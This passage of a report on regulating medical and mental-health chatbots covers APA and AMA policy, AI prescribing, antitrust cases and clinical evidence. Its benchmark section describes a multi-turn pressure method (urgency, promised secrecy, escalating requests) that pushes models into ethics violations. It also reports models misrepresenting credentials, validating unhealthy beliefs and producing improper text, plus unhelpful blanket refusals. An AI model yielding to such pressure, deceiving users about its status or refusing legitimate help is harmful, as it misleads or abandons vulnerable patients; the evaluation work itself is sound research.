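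Some of Jed's requests are also easier to grade than the APA's. The APA asks for persistent disclosure. Under Jed, the chatbot should repeat in the conversation that it is not human, and a notice beside the chat is not enough. The APA also asks for features that reduce dependence, and Jed calls for avoiding one tactic in particular, implying that the AI will be hurt or disappointed if the user leaves. A tester can check for this in a single reply by saying goodbye.

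The foundation advises technology companies on crisis protocols, so it too has an interest in the field. It offers no trial evidence that its stricter rules work better.

### People who have no therapist

S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur, had raised the main objection to this kind of warning in the Times article of February 2025. He thought chatbots still needed human supervision to conduct therapy, but that regulation should not hold them back when mental health providers are so scarce. By his count, a therapist giving one-hour sessions can help at most 40 people a week. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence of the shortage, an estimate that even in high-income countries only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment.

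Hatch's own evidence is weaker. He had 830 people compare ChatGPT's and clinicians' responses to fictional couples in therapy, and they rated ChatGPT's higher. Those ratings don't show whether the responses would help patients recover, and a sycophantic model would score well on them.

The American Psychological Association's advisory acknowledges that chatbots are cheap and available and can get around stigma, mistrust and a lack of local care, but warns that people in poor and rural areas may face a higher risk of dependence because they have few alternatives. Its final recommendation is to spend money on training and retaining human professionals, expanding insurance coverage and cutting paperwork. It calls putting unregulated chatbots ahead of that investment "an abdication of our responsibility".

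This is a reasonable answer to a legislator who hopes chatbots will save money on clinics. It does not help someone who needs support tonight, since a new training program will produce no therapists for years. For that person the alternative to a chatbot is often nothing, so a trial like Kuta's, which compares a chatbot with no treatment, makes the relevant comparison. Once a tool has shown benefit and no harm, the APA wants researchers to test it against established treatments rather than no treatment. Those trials would be more useful to patients who can choose between a chatbot and an established treatment.

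The psychologists in the APA's survey seem divided on whether chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available. Two in five were optimistic that they will.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she feels low most days, has no thoughts of suicide, can't afford a therapist and has four months left on a clinic's waiting list. Under the advisory, the chatbot should tell her that it is an AI and cannot replace professional care, which she already knows. The advisory does not say whether it should then teach her a technique from cognitive behavioral therapy, help her look for a cheaper clinic or only listen. It asks researchers to study whether AI can safely support people on waiting lists, but companies have to decide how their chatbots will respond before that research is done.

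## The American Medical Association's rules on AI and physician oversight

The AMA has adopted policies on medical AI since 2018. They deal mostly with who should supervise AI, who should pay for it and who is liable when it causes harm, and much less with what a chatbot should tell a patient. In November 2026 the AMA took the position that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Denying AI a license would keep untested products from practicing medicine, but it would also protect doctors from competition, so the AMA's own interests need more scrutiny here than in a guideline on blood pressure, for example.

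### How a proposed ban became a list of conditions

Three resolutions on autonomous AI reached the AMA's House of Delegates in June 2026. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), had earlier gone to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. Scope of practice means the acts that the law reserves to a licensed profession. The resolution asked the AMA to draft model legislation declaring that AI will not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also asked for legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the licensing boards, from enabling independent licenses for AI.

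The second resolution called for a ban on AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. The third, milder resolution would have accepted AI prescribing services if an appropriate body licensed them and physicians directly supervised them.

The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) describes mixed testimony. Some delegates wanted to refer the question for study because it was complex, and others objected that this would delay action. The committee recommended a combined text that kept the ban and added a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI.

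The House adopted the study but replaced the ban with five conditions. The AMA will now advocate for laws under which autonomous and semiautonomous tools in health care must:

1. work within the physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician;
2. respect continuity of care;
3. have transparent data, open to audit, that demonstrate safety and efficacy;
4. be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability and documentation;
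5. follow the AMA's existing AI policy.

The title is still "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", although the text no longer prohibits anything outright. But the first condition comes close to doing so, because a tool that works only at a doctor's direction is not practicing independently.

After a vote, staff update the AMA's policy database. If the House refers an item instead, the board of trustees can report back at a later meeting, as the AMA (2026) records in its follow-up to the 2025 votes. An adopted resolution mostly determines what the AMA lobbies for.

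### AI policy from 2018 to 2025

The AMA passed its first AI policy in June 2018 and called the technology "augmented intelligence", according to *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* in Becker's Hospital Review. The term reflects the view that AI should support physicians' decisions, not make them. The policy committed the AMA to promoting AI that is clinically validated, transparent and designed with help from practicing physicians.

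A year later, in 2019, the delegates adopted a policy on payment and liability, which Tyroch reprints. Under that policy, insurers should pay for clinical AI only if it has clinical validation and high-quality evidence. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures and carry malpractice insurance. Nobody should penalize doctors for not using AI while the standards are unsettled, or make them bear its costs "without sufficient payment".

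The delegates found generative AI harder to agree on. In June 2024 they debated a report and two resolutions intensely but put off a decision until November, The Hospitalist reported. The resulting policy, the AMA's most detailed, calls for a "qualified human" at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. With few exceptions, that person should be able to override the model.

The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner or pharmacist does not qualify, even for work that state law lets them do alone. The AMA also asks that physicians be involved earlier as the potential harm increases, and it rejects voluntary compliance by companies as insufficient.

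In November 2025 the AMA's delegates added a policy on training doctors and medical students to use AI. The association's *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* describes the policy.

### The decisions of 2026

In April 2026 the AMA sent Congress letters about mental health chatbots. The AMA's news service summarized the letters as four ways for Congress to make the chatbots safer. The APA had already published dozens of requests on the subject before the AMA wrote.

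The June meeting also covered clinical decision support, software that gives a doctor suggestions about a particular patient. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that an AMA science council found AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes still undetermined. The AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how these tools attribute and evaluate evidence. Doctors should be able to see where a recommendation came from and, for some tools, how strong the evidence is.

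Other AMA policies cover insurers that use AI to help with prior authorization, the decision whether to approve a treatment before paying for it. If an insurer refuses, the AMA wants it to give the doctor and patient the clinical logic, evidence and version history of any AI tool it used. It also wants insurers to audit these tools at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. Repeated audits would deal with updates better than a one-time certificate does.

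In October the AMA published three sets of proposals. One called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk, and another for clear accountability when clinical AI causes harm. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Becker's Hospital Review reported on October 13 that, under that proposal, agents must be supported by evidence before they are given clinical authority, and four questions guide decisions about liability and licensing.

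The November policy is firmer. In a press release headlined "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", the AMA distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The two positions can coexist, since an agent could gain authority over particular tasks without holding a license. But the October approach implies that better evidence could justify more independence, while a rule about who can be a physician does not depend on performance. If a future system made fewer mistakes than doctors, the AMA would still have to explain why the system could not practice under some other kind of license.

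### What a developer could put in a model specification

Most of these texts set out what hospitals, insurers or lawmakers should do. A few provisions concern how AI should deal with a patient. The table sorts the main ones by their use to a company writing rules for a model.

| AMA provision | Use in a model specification |
|---|---|
| Tell patients at the start that they are dealing with AI | Usable almost unchanged |
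| Label content for patients that AI generated | Usable, though the company must decide where the label goes |
| Let a patient request review by a licensed clinician | Usable only if the service has clinicians; otherwise the model can suggest seeing one |
| Show doctors the source and strength of the evidence | Adaptable, for example by telling a patient whether advice comes from trials or expert opinion |
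| Give a physician the power to override the model | A matter for the hospital's software and staffing |
| Carry malpractice insurance | A matter for the company |

Two graders would probably agree on whether a chatbot disclosed at the start that it was an AI, but they would agree on little else because the policies barely cover the medical content of an answer.

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that her ankles have swollen since she started amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and asks whether to stop taking it. Swollen ankles are a common side effect, but swelling with breathlessness can be a sign of heart failure. A good answer would mention the side effect, ask about her breathing and advise her to speak to the prescriber before stopping. Under AMA policy, the chatbot would identify itself as AI and perhaps suggest a clinician's review. For the medical content, a company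 would need drug information and a specialty society's guideline.

The 2024 policy mentions patients who ask chatbots about their symptoms. It says clinicians should know the risks and be ready to explain the limits of such advice, but it sets no rules for chatbot makers on how their products should handle these conversations.

The June conditions fit this woman's conversation badly because her chatbot has no treating physician to direct it. Applied literally, the first condition would rule out the conversation, or at least any part that counted as diagnosis or care management. If the condition applied only to tools that doctors and hospitals use, it would not cover her chatbot. The resolution covers AI "in healthcare" but doesn't specify which reading is correct. A developer could draw perhaps four lines of a specification from eight years of AMA policy, two of them about disclosure.

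### The dispute over AI that prescribes

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let Doctronic, which offers an online "AI doctor", renew some prescriptions without a physician approving each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for companies that want to test a product. According to a Politico report that month, the trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, and a renewal costs $4. It excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acts alone in that class.

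Tyroch cited Doctronic as one reason for the resolution. Another was the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin, Texas, which had written a model bill for state legislatures that would create an autonomous AI provider. The institute is not neutral either, because its founder, Joe Lonsdale, is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in health technology companies. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would make it possible for AI to prescribe if the FDA had approved it.

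After the June meeting, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wrote an article in The Salt Lake Tribune opposing unsupervised prescribing by AI. He argued that patients and physicians need to trust these systems, and that trust requires rigorous evaluation before anyone uses them in care. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that describes physicians' enduring responsibilities as human connection, clinical judgment and stewardship of technology.

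Whyte asked Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. Few would, but Utah's trial involves nearly the opposite case, a stable patient who wants more of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The chest pain argument therefore applies poorly to the trial, though renewals still carry risk. A patient's kidneys may have worsened since the last visit, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the first, and a renewal is sometimes the only time anyone checks for such problems.

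An opinion piece in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, argued the opposite the same week. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his coauthors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030, and they warn that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. *JAMA* is editorially independent of the AMA, and its publication of the article suggests that this independence holds in practice.

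Whyte replied that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which is "an art". This helps explain why doctors would still have work if AI made better diagnoses. But it is an awkward argument for restricting AI, because if diagnosis alone is not the practice of medicine, a chatbot that only diagnoses is not practicing medicine without a license.

### Whose interests physician oversight serves

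There is a substantial case that physician oversight protects patients. A physician can examine someone, notice that an account does not fit, and take responsibility for a decision. A careless doctor can lose a license, a penalty with no equivalent for Doctronic's software. Oversight also gives patients a person to sue, although the AMA's liability policy assigns responsibility for failures of autonomous systems to the developer. A software fault can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices, whereas one bad doctor sees perhaps 20 people a day.

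The case that oversight protects physicians' work rests partly on the AMA's other demands, including its policy on insurance. The AMA's board had proposed that "qualified, specialty-appropriate clinicians" review insurance refusals influenced by AI. The AMA record shows that the delegates instead required a physician licensed in the state and in the same specialty as the treating doctor. The reference committee said the change was for consistency with earlier policy, and a cardiologist is probably a better judge of a heart procedure than a general practitioner. But the new wording also excludes an experienced nurse practitioner or pharmacist from reviewing the refusal of a routine refill.

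At the same meeting, the AMA kept its policy against letting advanced practice nurses work without physicians in the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also affirmed its support for physician ownership and control of medical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. The AMA was defending physician leadership long before AI could write prescriptions, so its position on AI at least partly extends an older one to a new competitor. The votes are consistent with either a wish to protect physicians from competition or a belief that physicians give safer care.

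A patient who renews a prescription for $4 may skip an office visit that costs many times more. If the law requires a physician to approve each renewal, somebody has to pay the physician, and much of the saving disappears. It is normal for a professional association to be concerned with "sufficient payment," but the 2019 policy includes this concern in the same document as the rules on safety.

The delegates could have reduced suspicion by asking for a study comparing AI under a physician's supervision with the same AI working alone. In June they voted for the AMA to fund similar independent studies of non-physician practitioners, comparing patients of those who practice autonomously with patients of physician-led teams. For AI, they voted to require safety data and to study regulation and licensing, but did not ask for such a comparison.

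### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law has limited the AMA's power over rivals before. The defendants in the three relevant cases were health professionals who said they were protecting patients, but this did not help them.

The AMA's ethics rules once restricted how doctors could advertise and seek patients. They also discouraged certain contracts, such as those that paid doctors a salary or less than the usual rate. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1979 that these restrictions illegally suppressed competition and ordered the AMA to end them. A federal appeals court upheld a modified order in 1980. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1982, which left the order in place but set no national precedent.

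The order let the AMA keep reasonable rules against false or deceptive advertising. By analogy, the AMA could tell its members not to exaggerate what their AI tools can do. It would run a serious legal risk if it declared it unethical to work for Doctronic or to review AI prescriptions for less than a certain fee.

In the 1960s the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery that worked to contain and eliminate chiropractic. An AMA ethics rule barred physicians from associating professionally with practitioners the AMA considered unscientific, so doctors could not refer patients to chiropractors or accept patients from them. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976. A federal judge found in 1987 that the AMA had organized an illegal boycott, and the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed the decision in 1990.

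In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, the court found that the AMA's main motive for its boycott of chiropractors had been a genuine concern for scientific method in patient care. The AMA still lost because it had not shown that this concern was objectively reasonable throughout the boycott, or that it could not have met the concern in a way that restricted competition less, such as a public education campaign. The court did not rule that chiropractic was effective.

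The same two questions are useful for AI outside a courtroom too. Is the worry about unsupervised AI reasonable given current evidence, and would a measure less strict than requiring a physician to approve every decision address it? Such measures might include limits on which drugs an AI can renew, random audits, or automatic referral of patients with abnormal test results.

In about 2003, non-dentists in North Carolina began offering teeth whitening in shopping malls and salons for less than dentists charged. The state's dental board, on which practicing dentists held six of the eight seats, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many did. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the board was not immune from antitrust law. A board controlled by active members of the profession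 it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions.

Under the Court's ruling, a medical board run by practicing physicians would take a legal risk if it ordered an AI company out of the state on its own authority. It could avoid most of that risk by having a state official with no stake in the market review the order, with the power to veto it. The Court did not forbid professionals to sit on boards or decide whether teeth whitening in malls was safe.

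None of these cases stops the AMA from lobbying. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law does not apply to genuine attempts to persuade lawmakers, even when a business is trying to hurt its competitors. The June resolution calls for the AMA to "advocate for legislation and regulation", so the AMA can lawfully seek these restrictions on its rivals. If a legislature passes a law reserving prescribing to humans, antitrust law will generally not undo it, so the legislature has to judge whether the restriction is good for patients.

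### Does a physician's supervision improve results?

Few studies compare physician-supervised AI with the same AI working alone, which is the comparison that would settle the dispute. The best recent studies address parts of the question.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five written cases that required decisions about treatment and follow-up. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. They were 0.9 points lower, but the interval ran from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, so the trial could have missed an important difference in either direction.

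The AI clearly helped the doctors here. There is no sign that the doctors helped the AI, which is what a supervision requirement assumes.

Physician oversight is most valuable when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Two groups of physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

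These doctors let many errors through even though they had trained for the task. They probably caught others, since accepting every planted error would have lowered their scores by more than 14 points. Physician review therefore seems to catch some AI errors and miss others. The share it misses in practice will depend on how often the AI is wrong, because people who see hundreds of correct answers tend to stop checking.

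In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers designed a system around physician supervision from the start. The AI interviewed actors playing patients but could not give them individual medical advice. It wrote a summary and a proposed plan, which a primary care physician then edited and approved. In 60 scenarios, the AI took better histories and proposed better plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or primary care physicians working under the same restriction, and the final decisions were also better.

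The restriction probably put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because they normally advise the patients they interview. Since a physician approved every plan, the study cannot show what the approval added. It does show that a doctor can supervise without being present in the conversation, which would make oversight cheaper than an ordinary visit.

Evidence from real patients is stronger but concerns narrower tasks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI decided which scans needed only one. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than under ordinary screening (1.76). The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Having one radiologist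 instead of two read low-risk scans did no detectable harm, but a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test removing the doctor.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, bears on who is qualified to work with AI. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with an AI tool that checked their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have less training than physicians. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterward. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the AI was checking the clinicians' work rather than having its own work checked. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that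 only a physician can work safely with AI.

The warning in *JAMA* that doctors may lose skills has some support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The comparison was not randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed. If using AI did cause the decline, a rule that relies on physicians to catch AI's mistakes could become less effective the longer they use AI.

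Other evidence supports keeping professionals involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A physician who knows what to ask might close much of that gap, but so might a chatbot that asks better questions. The models in the study were also already old when it was published.

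Together, the studies support physician oversight where the AI is new, the stakes are high or the patient cannot tell what matters, but not requiring a physician to approve every decision indefinitely. The AMA's 2024 principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to potential harm fits this evidence better than the June requirement that a treating physician direct every autonomous tool.

Utah's trial moves in that direction by having physicians review renewals closely at first and less closely later. But 250 renewals is a small sample. If the physicians find no serious errors among them, the true error rate for that class of drug could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The state could learn much more by having physicians review a random share of later renewals, with some physicians making their own decisions before they see the AI's.

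## Ethics codes as tests of chatbot counselors

The AMA's policies barely cover what a chatbot should tell a patient. Ethics codes cover much more of how a professional should treat patients, and researchers have begun to grade chatbots against these codes. Chatbots have mostly scored poorly, though newer models often do better. The results are hard to interpret because the codes were written for human counselors, who have licenses, colleagues and client records.

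### The Brown University study

The most detailed study is *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues. The team, led by computer scientists at Brown University, worked with mental health practitioners from May 2023 to October 2024 and published the results in October 2025.

Seven peer counselors who worked with an online support platform did most of the testing. They had trained in techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts. They wrote prompts telling a language model to act as a CBT counselor, then played the client in 110 sessions. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. The counselors revised the prompts as they went and compared notes in weekly meetings. The researchers analyzed 60 of these discussions, not the private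 sessions.

Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers created these by taking public transcripts of real clients talking with human peer counselors and having the model write the next reply to a client's message. This put nobody at risk, but the clients in the transcripts were responding to the human counselors, so the psychologists could not see how anyone would have reacted to the model.

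The researchers sorted the practitioners' comments under 41 labels and merged these into 15 violations in five groups. They linked most of the groups to enforceable standards in the APA's ethics code.

| Group | Violations | APA standards cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing the user's experience | Basing judgments on professional knowledge |
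| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting | Avoiding harm; avoiding exploitation |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion | None |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | Avoiding unfair discrimination |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Relying on users to spot errors; poor handling of crises; exceeding its competence; abandonment | Staying within the boundaries of competence |

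In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The model called this a heavy burden, and the psychologists objected that it had reinforced the belief instead of questioning it. In another session, a client wrote that days like this were lonely and depressing. The model said it could not help and told the client to talk to a professional or someone they trusted, but did not name a service.

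Some of the 15 violations are questionable. One is that users without clinical knowledge are less likely to catch a model's mistakes, which is a fact about the users rather than the model's behavior. The evidence of gender bias was that messages about female abusers triggered warnings and messages about male abusers did not, but the platform's moderation software may have caused this difference. In one example of gaslighting, a model told a counselor that their own actions contributed to their problems. A human CBT therapist might say that too, and whether it was wrong depends on the rest of the session.

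Iftikhar and colleagues also didn't report how often any violation occurred or grade human counselors in the same way, and the models they tested were old by the time the paper came out. The study's strength is that practitioners spent months with the models and noticed faults that a list of test questions would probably miss, such as sessions that felt like lectures.

Iftikhar acknowledged in Brown University's *New study* (2025) that human therapists can commit the same violations, but said therapists answer to governing boards and can be liable for malpractice. Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist outside the team, noted that the work took a team of clinical experts more than a year. Companies release models faster than that, so researchers in 2026 mostly used other models for the grading.

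### Australian rules and the trouble with counting refusals

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *PsychEthicsBench*, Shen, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals are a good sign of ethical behavior in mental health. They drew 392 principles from five Australian codes and policy documents for psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote questions from these principles and scored each other's work. A psychologist and a psychiatrist refined the instructions and checked a sample. The final set has 1,377 multiple-choice and 2,612 open-ended questions, and includes 63 sample questions from the national psychology examination.

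GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, graded the open-ended answers. An answer counted as ethical only if its quality was acceptable and it broke none of eight kinds of rules, including those on credentials, confidentiality, competence and the use of another country's standards.

The 14 models tested were all small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and anyone can download them. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, answered ethically 84.8% of the time. The worst, SQPsychLLM-8B, did so 9.7% of the time, partly because more than half of its answers failed the quality check. Its developers had trained it on conversations between therapists and clients, which probably taught it to talk like a licensed therapist. In the worst models, more than 38% of answers misrepresented the model's professional status.

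The refusal rates depended heavily on the counting method. A search for stock refusal phrases flagged between 58% and 97% of each model's answers, while GPT-5-mini found appropriate refusals in only 1% to 38%. Across the 14 models, the rate of appropriate refusals has almost no correlation with the share of ethical answers (about −0.06). Without SQPsychLLM-8B, the correlation is about −0.7, so among the remaining models, those with more appropriate refusals tended to give a smaller share of ethical answers.

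Shen and colleagues argue that a refusal without explanation or warmth can discourage someone from seeking help, which supports the objection to "hard stops" in conversations about suicide. However, they did not report how well GPT-5-mini's verdicts matched human experts', so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### The APA's principles as a scoring scale

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on eight subjects, one of which is ethics. It covers six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six specialized in medicine or mental health. For the ethics part, each model chose an option and explained its choice in 125 dilemmas about issues such as confidentiality and whether to override a patient's wishes for the patient's own good.

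The benchmark reports the share of dilemmas in which the model picked the option in the answer key. It also reports GPT-4.1's ratings of the model's explanations, from 1 to 5, on each of the five general principles in the APA's code: doing good and avoiding harm, responsibility, integrity, justice, and respect for people's rights and dignity.

GPT-5.1 had the best explanations, averaging 4.55 out of 5, but the fewest correct choices, at 60%. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, chose correctly most often, at 76%, and its explanations averaged 4.23. The gap between those two is probably real, but with only 125 dilemmas, most of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

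One possible reason for the split is that Xiong and colleagues told the grader to ignore the choice itself, so a persuasive defense of the wrong option could earn full marks. Another is that the answer key is debatable. Good clinicians disagree about when to tell a teenager's parents something, and a model may explain both sides well and still miss the listed answer.

The five principles are also the aspirational part of the code, and they give a grader much less to check than a rule against false credentials does. Two psychologists could agree that an answer was bad but disagree on whether it should score a 2 or a 3 on justice.

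### Fifteen replies under pressure

These tests mostly grade single replies. In *When Support Crosses the Line* (October 2026), Wang, Jin and colleagues tested whether models keep following a rule when the user keeps pushing. They took 106 principles from five Chinese sources, including the national Mental Health Law and the Chinese Psychological Society's ethics code, and wrote 1,058 scenarios. In one, a user wants the model to decide whether she should leave her partner. The model first helps her think it over, but after more pressure it tells her to end the relationship.

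Another model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. It could apply pressure in ten ways, such as claiming urgency, promising secrecy, or gradually enlarging a small request. Before each message, software simulated 20 exchanges to find the most promising approach. It tried each approach and had Qwen3-32B judge the tested model's replies. A violation received a high reward, and a reply that looked risky received a small one. The software then used more of the remaining simulations on the approaches with the best results, while still returning to those it had tried least. The conversation ended at the first violation or after 15 replies.

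| Model | Violations in the first reply | Violations within 15 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 94.1% |

The other four models had rates between 53% and 81% within 15 replies. ChatCounselor, the worst of the nine, was built for mental health support.

GPT-5.5's 31% violation rate comes from conversations in which a search chose how to pressure the model, and it does not estimate the rate in ordinary conversations. When Wang and colleagues chose the ways of applying pressure at random instead, Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 56% to 31%, so the search accounts for much of the total. Two experts checked 100 conversations and found that about one in ten of the flagged violations was not a violation. But a distressed person may well push for days, and a test that stops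 after one reply would have missed most of GPT-5.5's failures.

### Whether newer models do better

In the Chinese study, GPT-5.5 had about 40% fewer violations than the older GPT-4.1. In Xiong's benchmark, GPT-5.1 handled simulated crises better than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, scoring 4.5 out of 5 against 3.9, but chose the listed option in fewer of the ethical dilemmas.

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a different task. The models drafted documents for professionals covered by 15 Russian-language ethics codes, including those for physicians, nurses and psychologists. Half the requests, if fulfilled, would break a clause of the professional's code. Each of these was paired with a harmless request set in the same situation, to detect models that refuse everything.

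Claude Sonnet 5 avoided a breach in 85% of improper requests and refused only 7 of 279 harmless ones. Eleven of the 14 model versions produced improper text more than 60% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B avoided a breach in 72% of cases, compared with 15% for the older, slightly larger Qwen3-32B. But DeepSeek's newer model did no better than its predecessor. Progress therefore depends on what each company trains its models to do. Warnings were a poor sign of progress, because 73% of the answers that warned but did not refuse still contained the improper text.

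These systems assist professionals rather than counsel people, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a distressed user. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026.

### Competence, confidentiality and referral without a therapist

Much of an ethics code cannot be tested on text. In a sample of 745 clauses from professional codes, Anichkov and colleagues found that a piece of writing could break only about one in five. About a third of the clauses contained no rule, and others covered what a professional does later, such as storing records. Writing replies is nearly all a chatbot does, so those later duties have to fall on the company.

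Suppose a truck driver tells a general-purpose chatbot that he drinks every evening, and that when he skipped a day last week, his hands shook and he sweated through his shirt. He wants to quit tomorrow and doesn't want his employer to find out. These symptoms suggest alcohol withdrawal, which can cause seizures and death, so he should not stop suddenly without medical advice.

| Duty | Carries over | Needs rewriting | Lapses |
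|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Being honest about limits | How anyone establishes competence | Stopping work when personal problems interfere |
| Confidentiality | Explaining at the start who may see what he writes | Who protects the records | Rules for discussing a case with colleagues |
| Referral | Recognizing that he needs a physician and helping him reach one | When to end or limit the conversations | Arranging cover during a vacation |

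**Competence.** Under the APA's code, psychologists practice within the limits of their education, training and experience. Most would refer the driver to a physician rather than plan his withdrawal themselves. A chatbot has no supervised clinical training, although it may have more information about withdrawal than many psychologists do. Test results for the current version of the model on this kind of problem would be a workable substitute.

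The code also lets psychologists give emergency help they aren't trained for if no other service is available, until the emergency ends or someone suitable can take over. That exception fits the chatbot well. It should tell the driver tonight that stopping suddenly is dangerous and that confusion or a seizure requires an ambulance. If it said only that it is not a doctor, it would stay within its competence but might leave him to have a seizure alone.

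**Confidentiality.** A psychologist would explain the limits of confidentiality and keep the driver's secret within them. A chatbot can't keep the secret, because its company stores the transcript, may let employees read it and may have to give it to a court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected conversations with licensed therapists from disclosure in federal court. A chatbot has no license, so that protection may not cover the driver's conversation with it.

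The duty to explain these limits on confidentiality therefore matters more for a chatbot than for a psychologist. A promise that "this stays between us" would be false, and two graders should easily agree on that. The company is responsible for protecting the records, and this conflicts with other good aims. For example, the APA's advisory on chatbots calls for people to review a sample of conversations, which a therapist could not allow without the client's consent or some legal basis.

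**Referral.** With the driver's permission, a psychologist could phone a physician, send notes and ask a week later whether he had gone. Most chatbots can do none of that. As with a suicidal user, they can only help him prepare to make the call himself and stay in the conversation. Iftikhar and colleagues list both exceeding one's competence and abandoning the client as violations, so a model can commit a violation either by continuing to counsel him or by stopping. One psychologist in their study suggested avoiding both by giving the crisis number with compassion and explaining the limits of the model's training.

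The duty to end treatment is the hardest to transfer to a chatbot. Psychologists must stop therapy when it no longer helps the client, and a waiting list gives them a practical reason to do so. A chatbot has no waiting list, and its company may earn more if the driver returns every night. A company could write a new rule, for example that the chatbot mentions seeing a physician again if he comes back a week later without having seen one, but the chatbot would have to remember him to follow it.

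Some duties are stricter for a chatbot. A human counselor who tells the driver "I understand" breaks no rule, but the practitioners in the Brown study considered the same words deceptive from a model. The duty to avoid such phrases has no direct source in the APA's code, which was written for human speakers. Banning them all could make replies colder. One peer counselor who said such phrases felt wrong from an AI also found the model's replies cold on sensitive topics, including suicidal thoughts.

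### One model for many countries

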